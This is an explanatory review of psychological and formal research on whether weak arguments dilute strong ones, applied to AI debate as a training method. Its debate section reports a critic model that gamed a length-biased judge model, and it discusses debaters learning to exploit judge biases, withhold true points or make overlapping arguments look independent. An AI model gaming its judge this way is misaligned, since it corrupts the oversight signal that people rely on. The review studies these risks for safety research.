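# Do weak arguments dilute strong ones when people judge arguments written by AI?

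## The question and the four rules a judge might follow

People who judge a dispute usually hear several arguments from each side, some strong and some weak, and must combine them into one verdict. Psychologists call it dilution when strong evidence loses some of its effect because weak or irrelevant material on the same side comes with it. Dilution now matters in practice for AI safety because of AI debate, a method for training AI systems. Two systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the verdict determines which debater the training rewards.

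Suppose side A has one argument of strength 8 out of 10 and three of strength 2, while side B has a single argument of strength 5. Which side wins depends on the judge's combining rule, meaning the way the judge turns the strengths of several arguments into one verdict. Four simple rules give these scores:

| Combining rule | What the verdict follows | Side A (8, 2, 2, 2) | Side B (5) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
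| Averaging | the mean strength of the arguments | 3.5 | 5 | B |
| Going by the maximum | the strongest argument alone | 8 | 5 | A |
| Adding | the total strength | 14 | 5 | A |
| Counting | the number of arguments, whatever their strength | 4 | 1 | A |

A loses only before the averaging judge, and would have won there too, 8 to 5, by giving only the strong argument. Adding one weak argument lowers A's mean to 5, a tie, and adding a second lowers it to 4, a loss. Yet each weak argument, heard alone, would have moved the judge a little in A's favour. A judge who goes by the maximum ignores the weak arguments. An adding judge gives A credit for them, though A would have won without it. A counting judge decides for A only because of them, since the strong argument alone would have tied, one to one.

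The four arguments on A's side form an argument set, which means all the arguments one side gives for one conclusion. Each is a separate reason that could hold even if the others failed. *Arguments in parallel vs arguments in series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes such arguments from the steps in a chain of reasoning, which is no stronger than its weakest step. A judge who marks down a chain for one bad step is therefore reasoning correctly, and this doesn't count as dilution.

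Real judges may mix the rules, and some versions of averaging also count the judge's starting impression as one more item in the average.

### What argument strength means

Argument strength is how far an argument, taken alone, moves a judge towards its conclusion. This definition is based on the argument's effect, and such definitions have a known weakness. The standard example comes from Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. In their elaboration likelihood model, people who think hard about a message respond to the quality of its arguments. To sort strong arguments from weak ones, they had one group rate a pool of arguments for persuasiveness. A second group then read messages built from either the high-rated or the low-rated arguments and reported their thoughts. A message counted as strong if those thoughts were mostly favourable.

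O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, objected that defining strong arguments as those people react well to does not explain what makes an argument strong. Writers can learn from this definition only that they should produce arguments people react well to. O'Keefe had earlier compared the finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers to the finding that bachelors are unmarried.

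*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) reports a partial check. Two analysts assessed Petty and Cacioppo's nine strong and nine weak arguments for a compulsory final exam at American universities, using a list of critical questions, such as whether something else could explain a rise in grades after a university introduced the exam. For the strong arguments, about 90% of the answers were favourable and 3% unfavourable, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones. So in this one widely used collection, the more persuasive arguments were also better arguments. The check was small and doesn't provide a general measure of strength.

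The circularity is less of a problem for studying combining rules than it might seem, because an experimenter can measure each argument alone with one group of people and the whole set with another, and the results could support any of the four rules. But many studies use ratings instead, and a person can rate an argument highly without changing their view at all.

The zero point of the scale causes more trouble, because a "weak" argument in Petty and Cacioppo's sense brings on mostly unfavourable thoughts and so may push people away from its conclusion even when it stands alone. If A's three weak arguments each have a strength of −2, the adding judge's score for A falls from 8 to 8 − 6 = 2, below B's 5, without any averaging. So when weak arguments lower persuasion, this is evidence against the adding rule only if those arguments help when heard alone.

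### How AI debate turns verdicts into training

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while at OpenAI. In its simplest form it goes like this:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts both to win more often.

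Irving and colleagues' running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports but can follow the exchange. Irving and colleagues wanted each debate to stay on a single line of argument like this one rather than list every consideration for and against. Their proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a debater whose only goal is to win does best by telling the truth.

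Researchers still build on the idea. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its company's work. The developer would train the agent through debate, and one of the argument's four main claims is that doing well at debate implies being mostly honest. The 2018 proposal let debaters choose their answers, but experimenters now often assign the sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater must defend an assigned statement for three rounds, may not concede, and is told that winning is its primary objective.

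Under such an objective, a debater learns to make whatever arguments win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models this way at Google DeepMind. One player solved a mathematics problem, a critic argued that the solution was wrong, and a weaker judge model, which the training never changed, voted eight times. Each player's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's output kept getting longer, and the critic came to win on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. Once the researchers capped critiques at 150 words or fewer, the judge stayed hard to fool for much longer than in a comparison run with no critic, as they had hoped.

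The judge model favored long critiques, and its verdicts were the critic's reward, so training rewarded length even though nobody at DeepMind had asked for it. This doesn't show which combining rule people follow, because the judge was a model and a long critique may contain one argument or ten. But a combining rule would affect training in the same way. An averaging judge rewards A for leaving out the three weak arguments, and a counting judge rewards A for including them, whether or not anyone has noticed which rule the judge follows. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) raise the general worry in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that if features of an argument unrelated to its correctness sway the judge, training may reward models for exploiting those features.

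### The discussion on LessWrong

AI safety writers first paid attention to the averaging claim in connection with public persuasion. *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* (Kokotajlo, 2023) relays a Twitter thread by Ronny Fernandez, who wrote that people tend to average the arguments for a claim rather than add them up or go by the best one. Someone who offers fifty passable arguments instead of one very good one will therefore impress few listeners. Fernandez, who had the case for AI risk in mind, also argued that a complicated thesis that becomes a social movement will start to look unreasonable, because the average argument for it gets worse even if the best one stays as good.

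According to an afterthought at the end of the thread, people probably take the minimum, unless they like the speaker, in which case they take the maximum. This changes the claim considerably. Side A still loses under the minimum, as it does under the average, because 2 is less than 5. But the two rules penalize weak arguments differently. A judge who takes the minimum lowers A's score all the way at the first weak argument and leaves it there for the next two, while a judge who averages lowers it a little further with each one.

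Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the claim was true, but it fitted his own experience, and Steven Adler had pointed him to a paper that might offer some empirical evidence for it. When people asked why he expected advanced AI soon, he would list his reasons from most to least important, and he often thought afterwards that he should have stopped after two. Listeners seized on the first dubious reason and made the whole conversation about it. A commenter called riceissa offered a more mundane explanation: it is easier to reply to a sketchy point than to say that one agrees with the good ones, so people's objections are little evidence of what they end up believing. Kokotajlo granted the point, but thought that in at least some cases the listener's final view had looked like an average. Remembered conversations can't settle this, but an experiment that records beliefs before and after could.

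riceissa also suggested a different rule: people add, but only while the running total stays above some level of plausibility, after which they stop listening. Order then matters. A judge who heard A's three weak arguments first might never take in the strong one. None of the four simple rules has any place for order.

Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, proposed a mixture, in which the strength of a set is

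$$w_1 \times \text{maximum} + w_2 \times \text{sum} + w_3 \times \text{mean},$$

with the weights left for data to fix. Side A's full set then scores $8w_1 + 14w_2 + 3.5w_3$, its strong argument alone scores $8(w_1 + w_2 + w_3)$, and side B scores $5(w_1 + w_2 + w_3)$. A's weak arguments cost it something as soon as $w_3$ is more than four thirds of $w_2$. They cost it the victory only when $w_3$ is more than $2w_1 + 6w_2$, which is a much taller order. Dilution could thus be common and still change few verdicts, and a study that records only who won would miss most of it.

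Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that weak arguments dissuade anyone who already has a strong one. He pointed instead to adversaries, who draw attention to the most objectionable thing the other side has said. In AI debate, B is such an adversary. B can use its turn to attack A's worst argument, and A may then lose even with a judge who would never have averaged the arguments unprompted. Irving and colleagues wanted a version of this, in which exposing a flaw in one of an opponent's arguments should be enough to win, however many others there are. They expected that human judges might find this unintuitive.

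Kokotajlo asked separately what people do with a set of arguments and what they ought to do with it. On the second question, *Arguments in parallel vs arguments in series* maintains that separate arguments for one position should together persuade at least as much as the best of them would alone. That rules out averaging but allows either adding or taking the maximum. An older run of LessWrong posts leans towards adding. According to *Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind*, many weak arguments generally give better predictions about human affairs than a single relatively strong one. The commenter Dagon added that the judge must first break the arguments down into evidence and remove any overlap. If A's three weak arguments are one argument in three wordings, the judge should count it once, as 2, instead of adding 2 + 2 + 2.

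Averaging also has a defence, which Fernandez gave: a bad argument is evidence about the person who makes it. It suggests either that the speaker has poor judgement, so their best argument may hide a flaw, or that they want to convince by any means available. The wish to convince tells the judge little in AI debate, because the judge knows from the start that both debaters want to win. Poor judgement is still of some relevance when the judge cannot check the strong argument directly.

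What a debater learns from the verdicts is a separate question from the other two. Even if averaging is a sensible way to judge a stranger's case, training before a judge who averages would still teach A to hold back true but minor points, including on questions that those points together should have decided.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough for debate to work. They expected debate to extend a good judge's abilities and worsen a bad judge's biases, perhaps with a threshold between the two, and they did not know which side of it people fall on. AI systems could not yet argue in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as the debaters. This is no longer necessary, since language models now write the debates that researchers show to human judges.

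Irving and Askell's advice on design has held up better. They wanted to know whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. An experiment with unpractised debaters can get this wrong, since honesty may win only because nobody has learned to lie well. Tests of rules for combining arguments have the same problem, because a judge who copes with an ordinary mix of good and bad arguments may do much worse against a debater that has learned in training what that judge rewards. Irving and Askell also stressed that debate is an engineering problem, in which the designers may select judges, train them and tell them how to decide. If people average by default, a designer can still try instructing them not to.

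## What formal models say a weak argument should do

### Averaging with a starting impression

The averaging rule owes its standard form to the psychologist Norman Anderson, who studied how people turn several pieces of information into one judgement. Anderson's is the version that also averages in the judge's starting impression, the view held before any argument. Noventa, Massidda and Vidotto (2010), in *Initial conditions in the averaging cognitive model*, give the rule in a form equivalent to

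$$R = \frac{w_0 s_0 + \sum_i w_i s_i}{w_0 + \sum_i w_i}$$

Here $R$ is the verdict, $s_i$ is the scale value of argument $i$, meaning the point on the scale towards which it pulls the judge, and $w_i$ is the weight the judge gives it. The starting impression has the value $s_0$ and the weight $w_0$. If every weight is 1 and the judge starts at 0, undecided, the verdicts come out like this:

| Arguments on one side | Calculation | Verdict |
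|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 / 2 | 4.0 |
| 8 and 6 | 14 / 3 | 4.67 |
| 8 and 2 | 10 / 3 | 3.33 |
| 8 and 8 | 16 / 3 | 5.33 |
| 8, 8 and 8 | 24 / 4 | 6.0 |

The argument of 2 moves an undecided judge from 0 to 1.0 on its own, so it supports its side by any ordinary test. But it lowers the same judge's position from 4.0 to 3.33 when it follows the argument of 8.

A little algebra gives the point at which help turns into harm. Let $W$ be the total weight of everything in the average so far, including the starting impression. A new argument with value $s$ and weight $w$ changes the verdict from $R$ to $(WR + ws)/(W + w)$, which is a change of

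$$\frac{w\,(s - R)}{W + w}.$$

Because the weights are positive, a new argument raises the verdict if its value $s$ is above the current verdict $R$, and lowers it if $s$ is below $R$. To help, an argument only has to exceed the current verdict, which is much lower than the value of the strongest argument. For example, an argument of 5 lowers the mean of A's arguments from 8 to 6.5, yet it raises the verdict from 4.0 to 4.33 because it also dilutes the starting impression. As the case improves, the verdict rises and a new argument needs a higher value to help. After three arguments of 8, the verdict is 6.0, and the same argument of 5 lowers it to 5.8.

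In the last rows of the table, each further argument with a value of 8 raises the verdict by less than the one before, and the verdict approaches 8 but never reaches it. A finding that six good arguments persuade better than three therefore does not refute averaging. It would be a serious problem for averaging if a weak argument raised a verdict that was already well above the argument's own value.

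Including the starting impression also reverses the result of the earlier example, in which A's arguments (8, 2, 2 and 2) had a lower plain average than B's single argument (5). If the judge starts undecided, with an impression of 0 that counts as much as one argument, A averages 14/5 = 2.8 and B averages 5/2 = 2.5, so A wins. This happens because the starting impression makes up half the weight in B's average but only a fifth in A's. A would still score higher with the strong argument alone (8/2 = 4.0), and B wins again if the starting impression has less than two thirds of the weight of an argument.

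In that calculation, the judge forms a separate verdict on each side and then compares them. A judge might instead keep one running verdict for the whole debate, counting B's arguments as negative. After A's 8 and B's −5, this verdict is 3/3 = 1.0. Because that is lower than the weak arguments' strength of 2, each of A's weak arguments now helps, raising the verdict to 1.25, then 1.4, then 1.5. So even a judge who averages may give a debater credit for weak arguments in a close debate, but weak arguments do harm when the debater is already well ahead.

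Nobody has settled what the starting impression is. Anderson first meant a person's opinion before receiving a message, and later allowed that it might be the product of a whole field of beliefs and memories. Noventa and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed way to treat it. They also point out that an experimenter who crosses three versions of one item with three versions of another gets only nine verdicts from which to estimate the model's fourteen unknown values and weights. Researchers usually address this by also collecting verdicts on each item alone. When a study reports only verdicts on whole sets, the model can fit a wide range of possible results.

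Equal weights are another simplifying assumption. In an experiment on how likeable people seem from two or four adjectives, Birnbaum and Jou (1990) found that the weight of each adjective depended on the others, and that less favourable adjectives got more weight. If arguments work the same way, weak ones do more damage than the table shows. Suppose half a unit of weight shifts from the stronger of two arguments to the weaker. The second argument then needs a value above 5.33 to raise the verdict, rather than above 4, and an argument with a value of 5, which used to raise the verdict, lowers it to 3.83. The experiment doesn't show whether people treat a poor argument in a dispute like an unflattering adjective.

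### The Bayesian benchmark

The usual standard for how judges ought to combine arguments is Bayes' rule, in which each argument has a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The judge multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of each argument in turn:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots$$

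If a reader starts from even odds, one strong argument with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.889. Three weak arguments with a ratio of 1.2 each, if they are independent, then multiply the odds by 1.2³ = 1.728. This raises the odds to about 13.8 to 1 and the probability to 0.933.

Tania Lombrozo's example in NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* shows how weak a ratio of 1.2 is. One bag holds 45 caramels and 55 red candies, another holds 55 caramels and 45 green ones, and you draw a caramel from one of them without knowing which. The caramel favours the second bag by 55 to 45, a ratio of about 1.22, and slightly raises the probability that you drew from it, from 50% to 55%.

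On a scale of log odds, Bayes' rule is the adding rule, because multiplying ratios adds their logarithms. An argument with a ratio above 1 therefore never hurts its own side. Three weak arguments add little once a debater has convinced the judge, but they can rightly decide a close case. If B has an argument with a ratio of 10 in the other direction, A's strong argument alone leaves A's claim at odds of 8 to 10, a probability of 0.444. Adding the three weak arguments raises the odds to 13.8 to 10, a probability of 0.580, so A should win.

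All this assumes that the arguments are independent. When they overlap, the judge has to consider how much each new argument changes the odds given the ones already heard. In the earlier case of one weak argument in three wordings, the second and third have a ratio of 1 once the judge has heard the first, so the probability is 0.906 instead of 0.933. If all three restate the strong argument, the probability stays at 0.889. Overlap can therefore make weak arguments worthless, but this doesn't make them harmful.

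Independence also affects when many weak arguments should beat a strong one. Eleven independent arguments with likelihood ratios of 1.2 together fall just short of one argument with a ratio of 8, and a twelfth raises their combined ratio to 8.9. With ratios of 2, four arguments are enough. But if the weak arguments overlap so much that each adds only half as much to the log odds as the one before, even an endless list that starts at 1.2 can never multiply the odds by more than 1.44. The LessWrong claim that many weak arguments usually beat one relatively strong one therefore depends on the arguments' independence as much as their number, and a debater who wants a long list has an incentive to produce arguments that only look independent.

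When weak evidence follows strong evidence on the same side, the Bayesian judge should become more confident and the averaging judge less confident. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* (Lopes, 1981) used this difference to test which rule people follow. In one of its two experiments, 39 students judged from samples of ten parts whether a milling machine was making its parts too large or too small. A machine with the first fault made about 75% of its parts large, and one with the second made about 75% small. Each large part therefore multiplies the odds of "too large" by 3, and each small part divides them by 3. Nine large parts and one small one multiply the odds by 3⁸ = 6,561, while six large and four small multiply them by 3² = 9. The students rated one sample, then saw a second from the same machine and revised their rating.

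Of the revisions students made, 92% went in the right direction when the stronger sample came second, but only 25% did when the weaker one came second. Yet the students did see the weak samples as support. They gave a first sample of six large and four small a mean rating of 0.67, where 0.5 was neutral. In the other experiment, with 41 students and slightly different hypotheses, 86% to 92% of revisions were right when the stronger sample came second, and 29% to 35% were right when the weaker one did.

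This is strong evidence for averaging because the set-up rules out the usual alternative explanations. The students knew that the two samples were independent, so they had no overlap to correct for, and no advocate had picked the samples to persuade them. But samples of parts from a milling machine differ greatly from arguments. Their strength can be measured by counting, and a new sample is very easy to compare with the last one.

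Lopes thought that people take in one item at a time, compare it with their current rating, and move the rating some way towards it, rather than calculating an average. The result looks like an average, but it depends on the order. When a sample of one large and nine small parts came before one of eight large and two small, the students' mean rating was 0.59, on the side of "too large". In the reverse order it was 0.28. The correct answer is 0.10 both times, because the small parts outnumber the large ones by eleven to nine. A judge who works like this would favour whichever debater speaks last, and may not notice that an argument repeats an earlier one, because the judge retains only the earlier argument's effect on the rating.

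Lopes describes an experiment by Eils, Seaver and Edwards, who asked one group of people for their total certainty over a series of samples and another group for their average certainty, then converted both into odds. The odds from the averages were closer to the correct ones. If people are going to average anyway, it may be better to ask them for an average and calculate the total from it.

### What a weak argument reveals about the speaker

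People choose their arguments, rather than drawing them at random like caramels from a bag. If a letter of reference praises only the candidate's taste in ties, most employers will think less of the candidate, because a referee with something better to report would have reported it. The relevant likelihood ratio is therefore the one for the referee's choice to write this, which can be below 1 even though good taste in ties, taken alone, counts in the candidate's favour.

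Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists at Brown University, coined the term "weak evidence effect" for cases in which weak evidence for a claim lowers belief in it. *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes one of their experiments. About a month before the 2010 American midterm elections, 98 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives. Some read only that the elections were coming up. Others also read that the *Denver Post* had endorsed Ryan Frazier, a Republican in a hotly contested Colorado district. Those who read about the endorsement gave an average rating of 56.3 and the rest gave 64.8, according to NHPR, although a separate group agreed that the endorsement supported a Republican win. The people who read about the endorsement were also less willing to bet on the Republicans when they could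 choose between $10 for certain and $30 if the Republicans won.

Brown University (2011) reports five such experiments, two of which involved bets. In one, people who learned that the power to a fridge had been off for half an hour were *less* inclined to bet that the milk would spoil. The psychologists' explanation is that people who read about one cause think about it and neglect the others, whereas people who read about none supply their own reasons, which are usually better. In the election study, the endorsement led participants to neglect whatever else they knew about the Republicans' chances. This explanation doesn't depend on suspicion of a speaker.

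The averaging model can reproduce these numbers only if participants gave the endorsement more weight than everything they already believed. If 64.8 is the starting impression and 50 is neutral, an endorsement with a value above 50 needs at least 1.35 times the weight of those prior beliefs to bring the average down to 56.3. One newspaper's view of one candidate doesn't deserve that much weight, which fits the explanation that people focus on whatever is in front of them. However, none of the participants had read a strong argument. They had only their own reasons to set against the weak evidence, and those may be easier to disregard than an argument on the same page.

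Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, put the speaker at the centre. Their model has three layers:

1. A literal listener, $L_0$, takes each piece of evidence at face value.
2. A speaker who wants the listener to believe $w^*$ chooses among true pieces of evidence, picking $u$ with a probability proportional to $L_0(w^* \mid u)^{\beta}$. At $\beta = 0$ the speaker picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the speaker almost always picks the most persuasive piece.
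3. A pragmatic listener knows that the speaker chooses in this way, and applies Bayes' rule to the choice.

To test it, they invented a game called the Stick Contest. Five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, are hidden from a judge. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each may show the judge exactly one. One contestant gets a reward if the judge decides the sticks' average length is more than five inches, and the other gets a reward if the judge decides it is less. The judge knows all of this.

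Suppose the sticks are whole numbers of inches, with every length equally likely, and the "long" contestant shows a six-inch stick. Before that, the chance that the sticks average more than five inches was about 47%. If the contestant picked the stick at random, the chance rises to 54%. If the contestant always shows the longest stick, then no stick is longer than six inches, and the chance drops to under 3%. The same true, mildly favourable evidence can therefore raise or lower the judge's estimate, depending on how the judge thinks it was chosen.

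The experiment's 723 participants first saw an example set of sticks, measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and picked which ones each contestant would show. Each participant then judged a new contest, rating their belief from 0 ("definitely shorter") to 100 ("definitely longer") after seeing the first stick. Two thirds of them (485) had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw a weak one, their average belief in that contestant's side fell to 34.7, below the neutral 50. Among the other 238, who had expected contestants to hold back at first, average belief stayed at 50.1.

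That difference is the best evidence for the account, since a theory that ignores the speaker gives no reason to expect it. The formal comparison of models is less decisive. In the main rival model, evidence must clear a "minimum acceptable strength" before it counts in favour of a claim. On a score that penalizes flexible models, where lower is better, Barnett and colleagues' model got −16.4 and the rival −13.3, each with a standard error of more than 9. Participants were also grouped by their own expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. Everyone had to think about the contestants' strategy before judging, so the effect may be smaller among judges who aren't prompted to do so.

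In a debate, a weak argument usually comes with a strong one, so the account's main premise no longer holds. A judge who has just seen a nine-inch stick cannot infer from a six-inch one that there are no long sticks. But the judge can still infer something about the hidden sticks. Suppose each contestant shows two sticks, and the judge expects them to be the two longest. If the "long" contestant shows a nine and a six, the other three can't be longer than six, and the chance that the average of all five is above five is 41%. Under the original rules, a nine shown as the longest stick gives 69%. Showing a weaker second stick could therefore still hurt the contestant's case, but Barnett and colleagues did not test this, because their contestants never showed a second stick.

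Whether a weak argument hurts a real speaker depends on what the judge would have assumed if the speaker had stopped after the strong one. A judge who would have assumed the speaker had more good arguments infers from the weak one that there are none. If the judge would have assumed the speaker had nothing more to say, the weak argument helps slightly. In AI debate, a word limit makes the unfavourable inference more natural, because a debater that uses scarce words on a poor argument presumably had nothing better to say. The rival model applies more directly. If a strong opening raises the standard for an acceptable argument, a weak argument that follows it falls short and counts against its own side. The averaging model also has such a standard, which is the judge's current verdict.

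### When good reasons are superfluous

Even good reasons may arouse suspicion if there are too many. *The lady doth protest too much!* (Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that giving reasons takes effort, so a sensible speaker gives them only when the listener is likely to disagree. A listener who hears an elaborate defence of something that seemed fine may therefore conclude that there was something to object to.

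In their model, the speaker weighs a penalty for giving reasons against how much the reasons would raise the log of the probability that the listener will find an action good enough. Their simulations use an action whose goodness the listener puts at about 5, with a standard deviation of 2, a threshold of 3, reasons that raise the listener's estimate by 2, and a penalty of 1.5. This listener already thinks the action is 84% likely to pass. Reasons would raise that to 98%, which adds only 0.15 to the log probability, so the speaker should not give them. For a listener who starts at 0, reasons raise the probability from 7% to 31%, which adds 1.53 and just exceeds the penalty. If the speaker does give the first listener reasons, he can therefore infer that she thought he was more like the second.

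His new estimate depends on how seriously he takes the opinion she seems to have expected. If he ignores it, her reasons raise his estimate from 5 to 7. If he adopts it completely, he starts again from 0 and her reasons raise his estimate only to 2. In this simplified version, if he gives the expected opinion more than 40% of the weight, his estimate ends up below 5, which is where it would have stayed if she had given no reasons.

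Pulapura and colleagues tested the idea on 60 people, who read text messages in which one character told a friend about something she had done, giving either no reasons or four strong ones. Some of the actions were trivial, such as ordering a takeaway, and others serious, such as moving to a new flat. Participants rated how favourably she had expected her friend to feel about it, and how favourably the friend would feel now.

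For trivial actions, the four reasons lowered the first rating, as the model implies, because people inferred that she had expected disapproval. For serious actions, the reasons did not lower it. The friend's final opinion improved with reasons only when the action was serious, and stayed about the same when it was trivial. The suspicion may have cancelled out the evidence, as Pulapura and colleagues suggest, or opinions of something as trivial as a takeaway may have had little room to improve. In the serious conversations the friend had also hinted at wanting an explanation, so the difference may be partly due to the hint rather than the stakes. The study compared only zero and four reasons, so it could not have detected a peak at one or two.

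The two accounts of the speaker suit different conversations. Friends don't normally argue for what they both accept, so an argument between them suggests that they don't both accept the claim. Debaters argue because the rules require it, so superfluous reasons do little to support that inference, though a long list might still make a debater look biased or desperate. The inference that Barnett and colleagues describe fits AI debate much better, because it concerns an advocate who is expected to present the best available evidence.

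### Quality first, number first, or a trade-off

Researchers in formal argumentation, a branch of AI and logic, approach the problem from the other end. They write down the properties that a rule for combining arguments might have and prove which of them can go together. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, study networks in which each argument has a basic strength between 0 and 1 and can attack others. An attack lowers the final strength of its target. They identify three policies for the case in which a few strong attackers on one argument compete with many weak attackers on another:

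- *Quality precedence*: the argument that faces the strongest single attacker ends up weaker, however many attackers the other one has.
- *Cardinality precedence*: the argument with more attackers ends up weaker, however feeble they are, provided their strength is above zero.
- *Compensation*: in at least some cases, several weak attackers do exactly as much damage as one strong one.

No rule can follow two of these policies at once. Amgoud and colleagues think each suits some situations. If a Fields medallist makes a claim about mathematics and three students assert the opposite, quality should probably come first. In a dispute over which of two YouTubers is best, where each argument is that some viewer follows one and not the other, counting the viewers is a reasonable start.

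Their rule for quality precedence divides the target's basic strength by one plus the final strength of its strongest attacker. Their rule for cardinality precedence divides it by one plus the number of attackers plus the attackers' mean strength. For compensation, one can divide by one plus the sum of the attackers' strengths. Take a target with a basic strength of 1 and let side A attack it, first with an argument of 0.8 alone and then with three more of 0.2:

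| Rule | Target after 0.8 alone | Target after 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality first | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Number first | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Sum | 0.56 | 0.42 |

These correspond to taking the maximum, counting (with the mean used to break ties) and adding. A set of arguments for one conclusion is more naturally a case of support than of attack. Amgoud and Ben-Naim treat support separately in *Evaluation of Arguments from Support Relations*. But with only two possible answers, an argument for A's answer is an attack on B's, so it is easy to translate between the two.

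None of the three rows in the table shows the effect of averaging, since the target never recovers when A adds weak attacks. The number-first rule includes a mean, but a new attacker adds 1 to the count and lowers the mean by less than 1, if at all. Amgoud and colleagues prove more generally that, under any rule that meets six of their basic conditions, an argument cannot end up stronger than another with the same basic strength if its attackers are at least as numerous and as strong. A judge who averages violates this result whenever a weak argument from A makes B's answer look better.

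## Experiments that add irrelevant information to relevant evidence

Whether an irrelevant item changes the verdict depends on how the judge combines evidence. A judge who adds gives the item a strength of 0, so the verdict doesn't change, and a judge who goes by the strongest item ignores it. A judge who averages includes it as a neutral item, which moves the verdict towards the middle. Psychologists have run versions of this test since the 1970s, calling information diagnostic if it helps to answer the question and nondiagnostic if it doesn't.

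### Predicting a student's grades

The best-known version comes from Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley's *The Dilution Effect* (1981), in which people predicted a student's grade point average. Those told only that he studied 31 hours a week, or only 3, made extreme predictions. Others were also told irrelevant facts, such as how many plants he kept, and their predictions were closer to the average, sometimes much closer. This summary comes from Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989), which used the same task in a larger experiment.

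The test works only if the plants really are irrelevant. Tetlock and Boettger checked this by asking other people, as Nisbett and colleagues had done. A class of 45 students marked each of 50 facts with a plus if it suggested high grades, a minus if it suggested low ones and a zero if it was of no value. A fact counted as nondiagnostic if at least 80% gave it a zero. Facts that mean nothing on their own might mean something together, so 15 more people judged a person described by the whole set, and they found nothing useful in it either. People might also take occasional tennis as a sign of an ordinary student, in which case average grades would be the right prediction. Most of another group of 40 people rejected that interpretation.

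With the facts sorted in this way, participants who expected no questions about their answers placed the student 0.575 points from the university's average of 3.0 when they knew only his study hours. Adding the irrelevant facts reduced this distance to 0.315 points, so the study hours had 45% less effect. For averaging to produce this reduction, the irrelevant facts together would need about 0.8 times the weight of everything else, including the starting impression.

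Nisbett and colleagues instead proposed that people predict poor grades for someone who resembles their picture of a poor student. Each feature the person shares with that picture increases the resemblance, and each unshared feature reduces it. Suppose a shared feature adds one point and an unshared one subtracts a quarter of a point. Studying 3 hours a week then scores 1, and adding tennis and house plants lowers the score to 0.5. The result looks like averaging, even though people are judging similarity and not averaging the evidence.

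### Beads and faces

Dilution also occurs in tasks that don't involve judging whether a person resembles something. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, describe an experiment that James Shanteau published in 1975. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red ones, and another held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each back, and after every two draws people estimated the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box. After two white beads, each further pair contained one white and one red, which together favor neither box.

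| Beads drawn | Mean estimate | Averaging | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 69.3% | 69.2% | 84.5% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 64.0% | 63.9% | 84.5% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 60.6% | 60.9% | 84.5% |

The averaging column assumes that a white bead pulls the estimate towards 100%, a red bead pulls it towards 0%, and the starting impression of 50% weighs as much as 3.2 beads. Only the 3.2 was chosen to fit the data, and the fit is very close. But the red bead came last in each pair, so estimates would also have drifted downwards if people just moved them towards the latest bead, as Lopes thought her students did.

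Experiments with beads still require people to judge probabilities, which they often misunderstand. Hotaling and colleagues used faces instead. They blended photographs of two men, called Jones and Smith, and asked 19 students which man each blend resembled more. The top half of a face might be strong evidence for Jones and the bottom half weak evidence for Jones. The researchers adjusted these strengths to each student's ability. The two halves were aligned in some faces and slightly offset sideways in others.

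Hotaling and colleagues compared students' accuracy on each whole face with their accuracy on its stronger half alone. When the halves were aligned, adding the second half raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average. When they were misaligned, it lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. The loss was largest when a strong half was paired with a weak one. The weak halves were real evidence, since students used them correctly when those halves pointed to the other family. So dilution can occur without words or a speaker, and weak support can cause it, just as irrelevant material can. But the effect was small, and Hotaling and colleagues chose the comparison that best isolates it only after the main analysis.

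They suggest that attention moves back and forth between the halves of a split face, so each glance at the weak half replaces one at the strong half. If one half points to Jones in 75% of glances and the other in 55%, switching evenly between them gives 65%, less than the 75% from the stronger half alone. Combining the two by Bayes' rule would give 79%. On this theory, people looking at an ordinary face sometimes take in both halves at once, which makes their judgments more accurate.

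An earlier report on the experiment, *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), does not fit well with part of this. The researchers also used upside-down faces, which people have had little practice in recognising. Turning the faces over should have made it harder to take in both halves at once, but it did not increase dilution. The researchers also found that two weak halves worked better together than either did alone, which averaging with a starting impression can explain but plain averaging can't.

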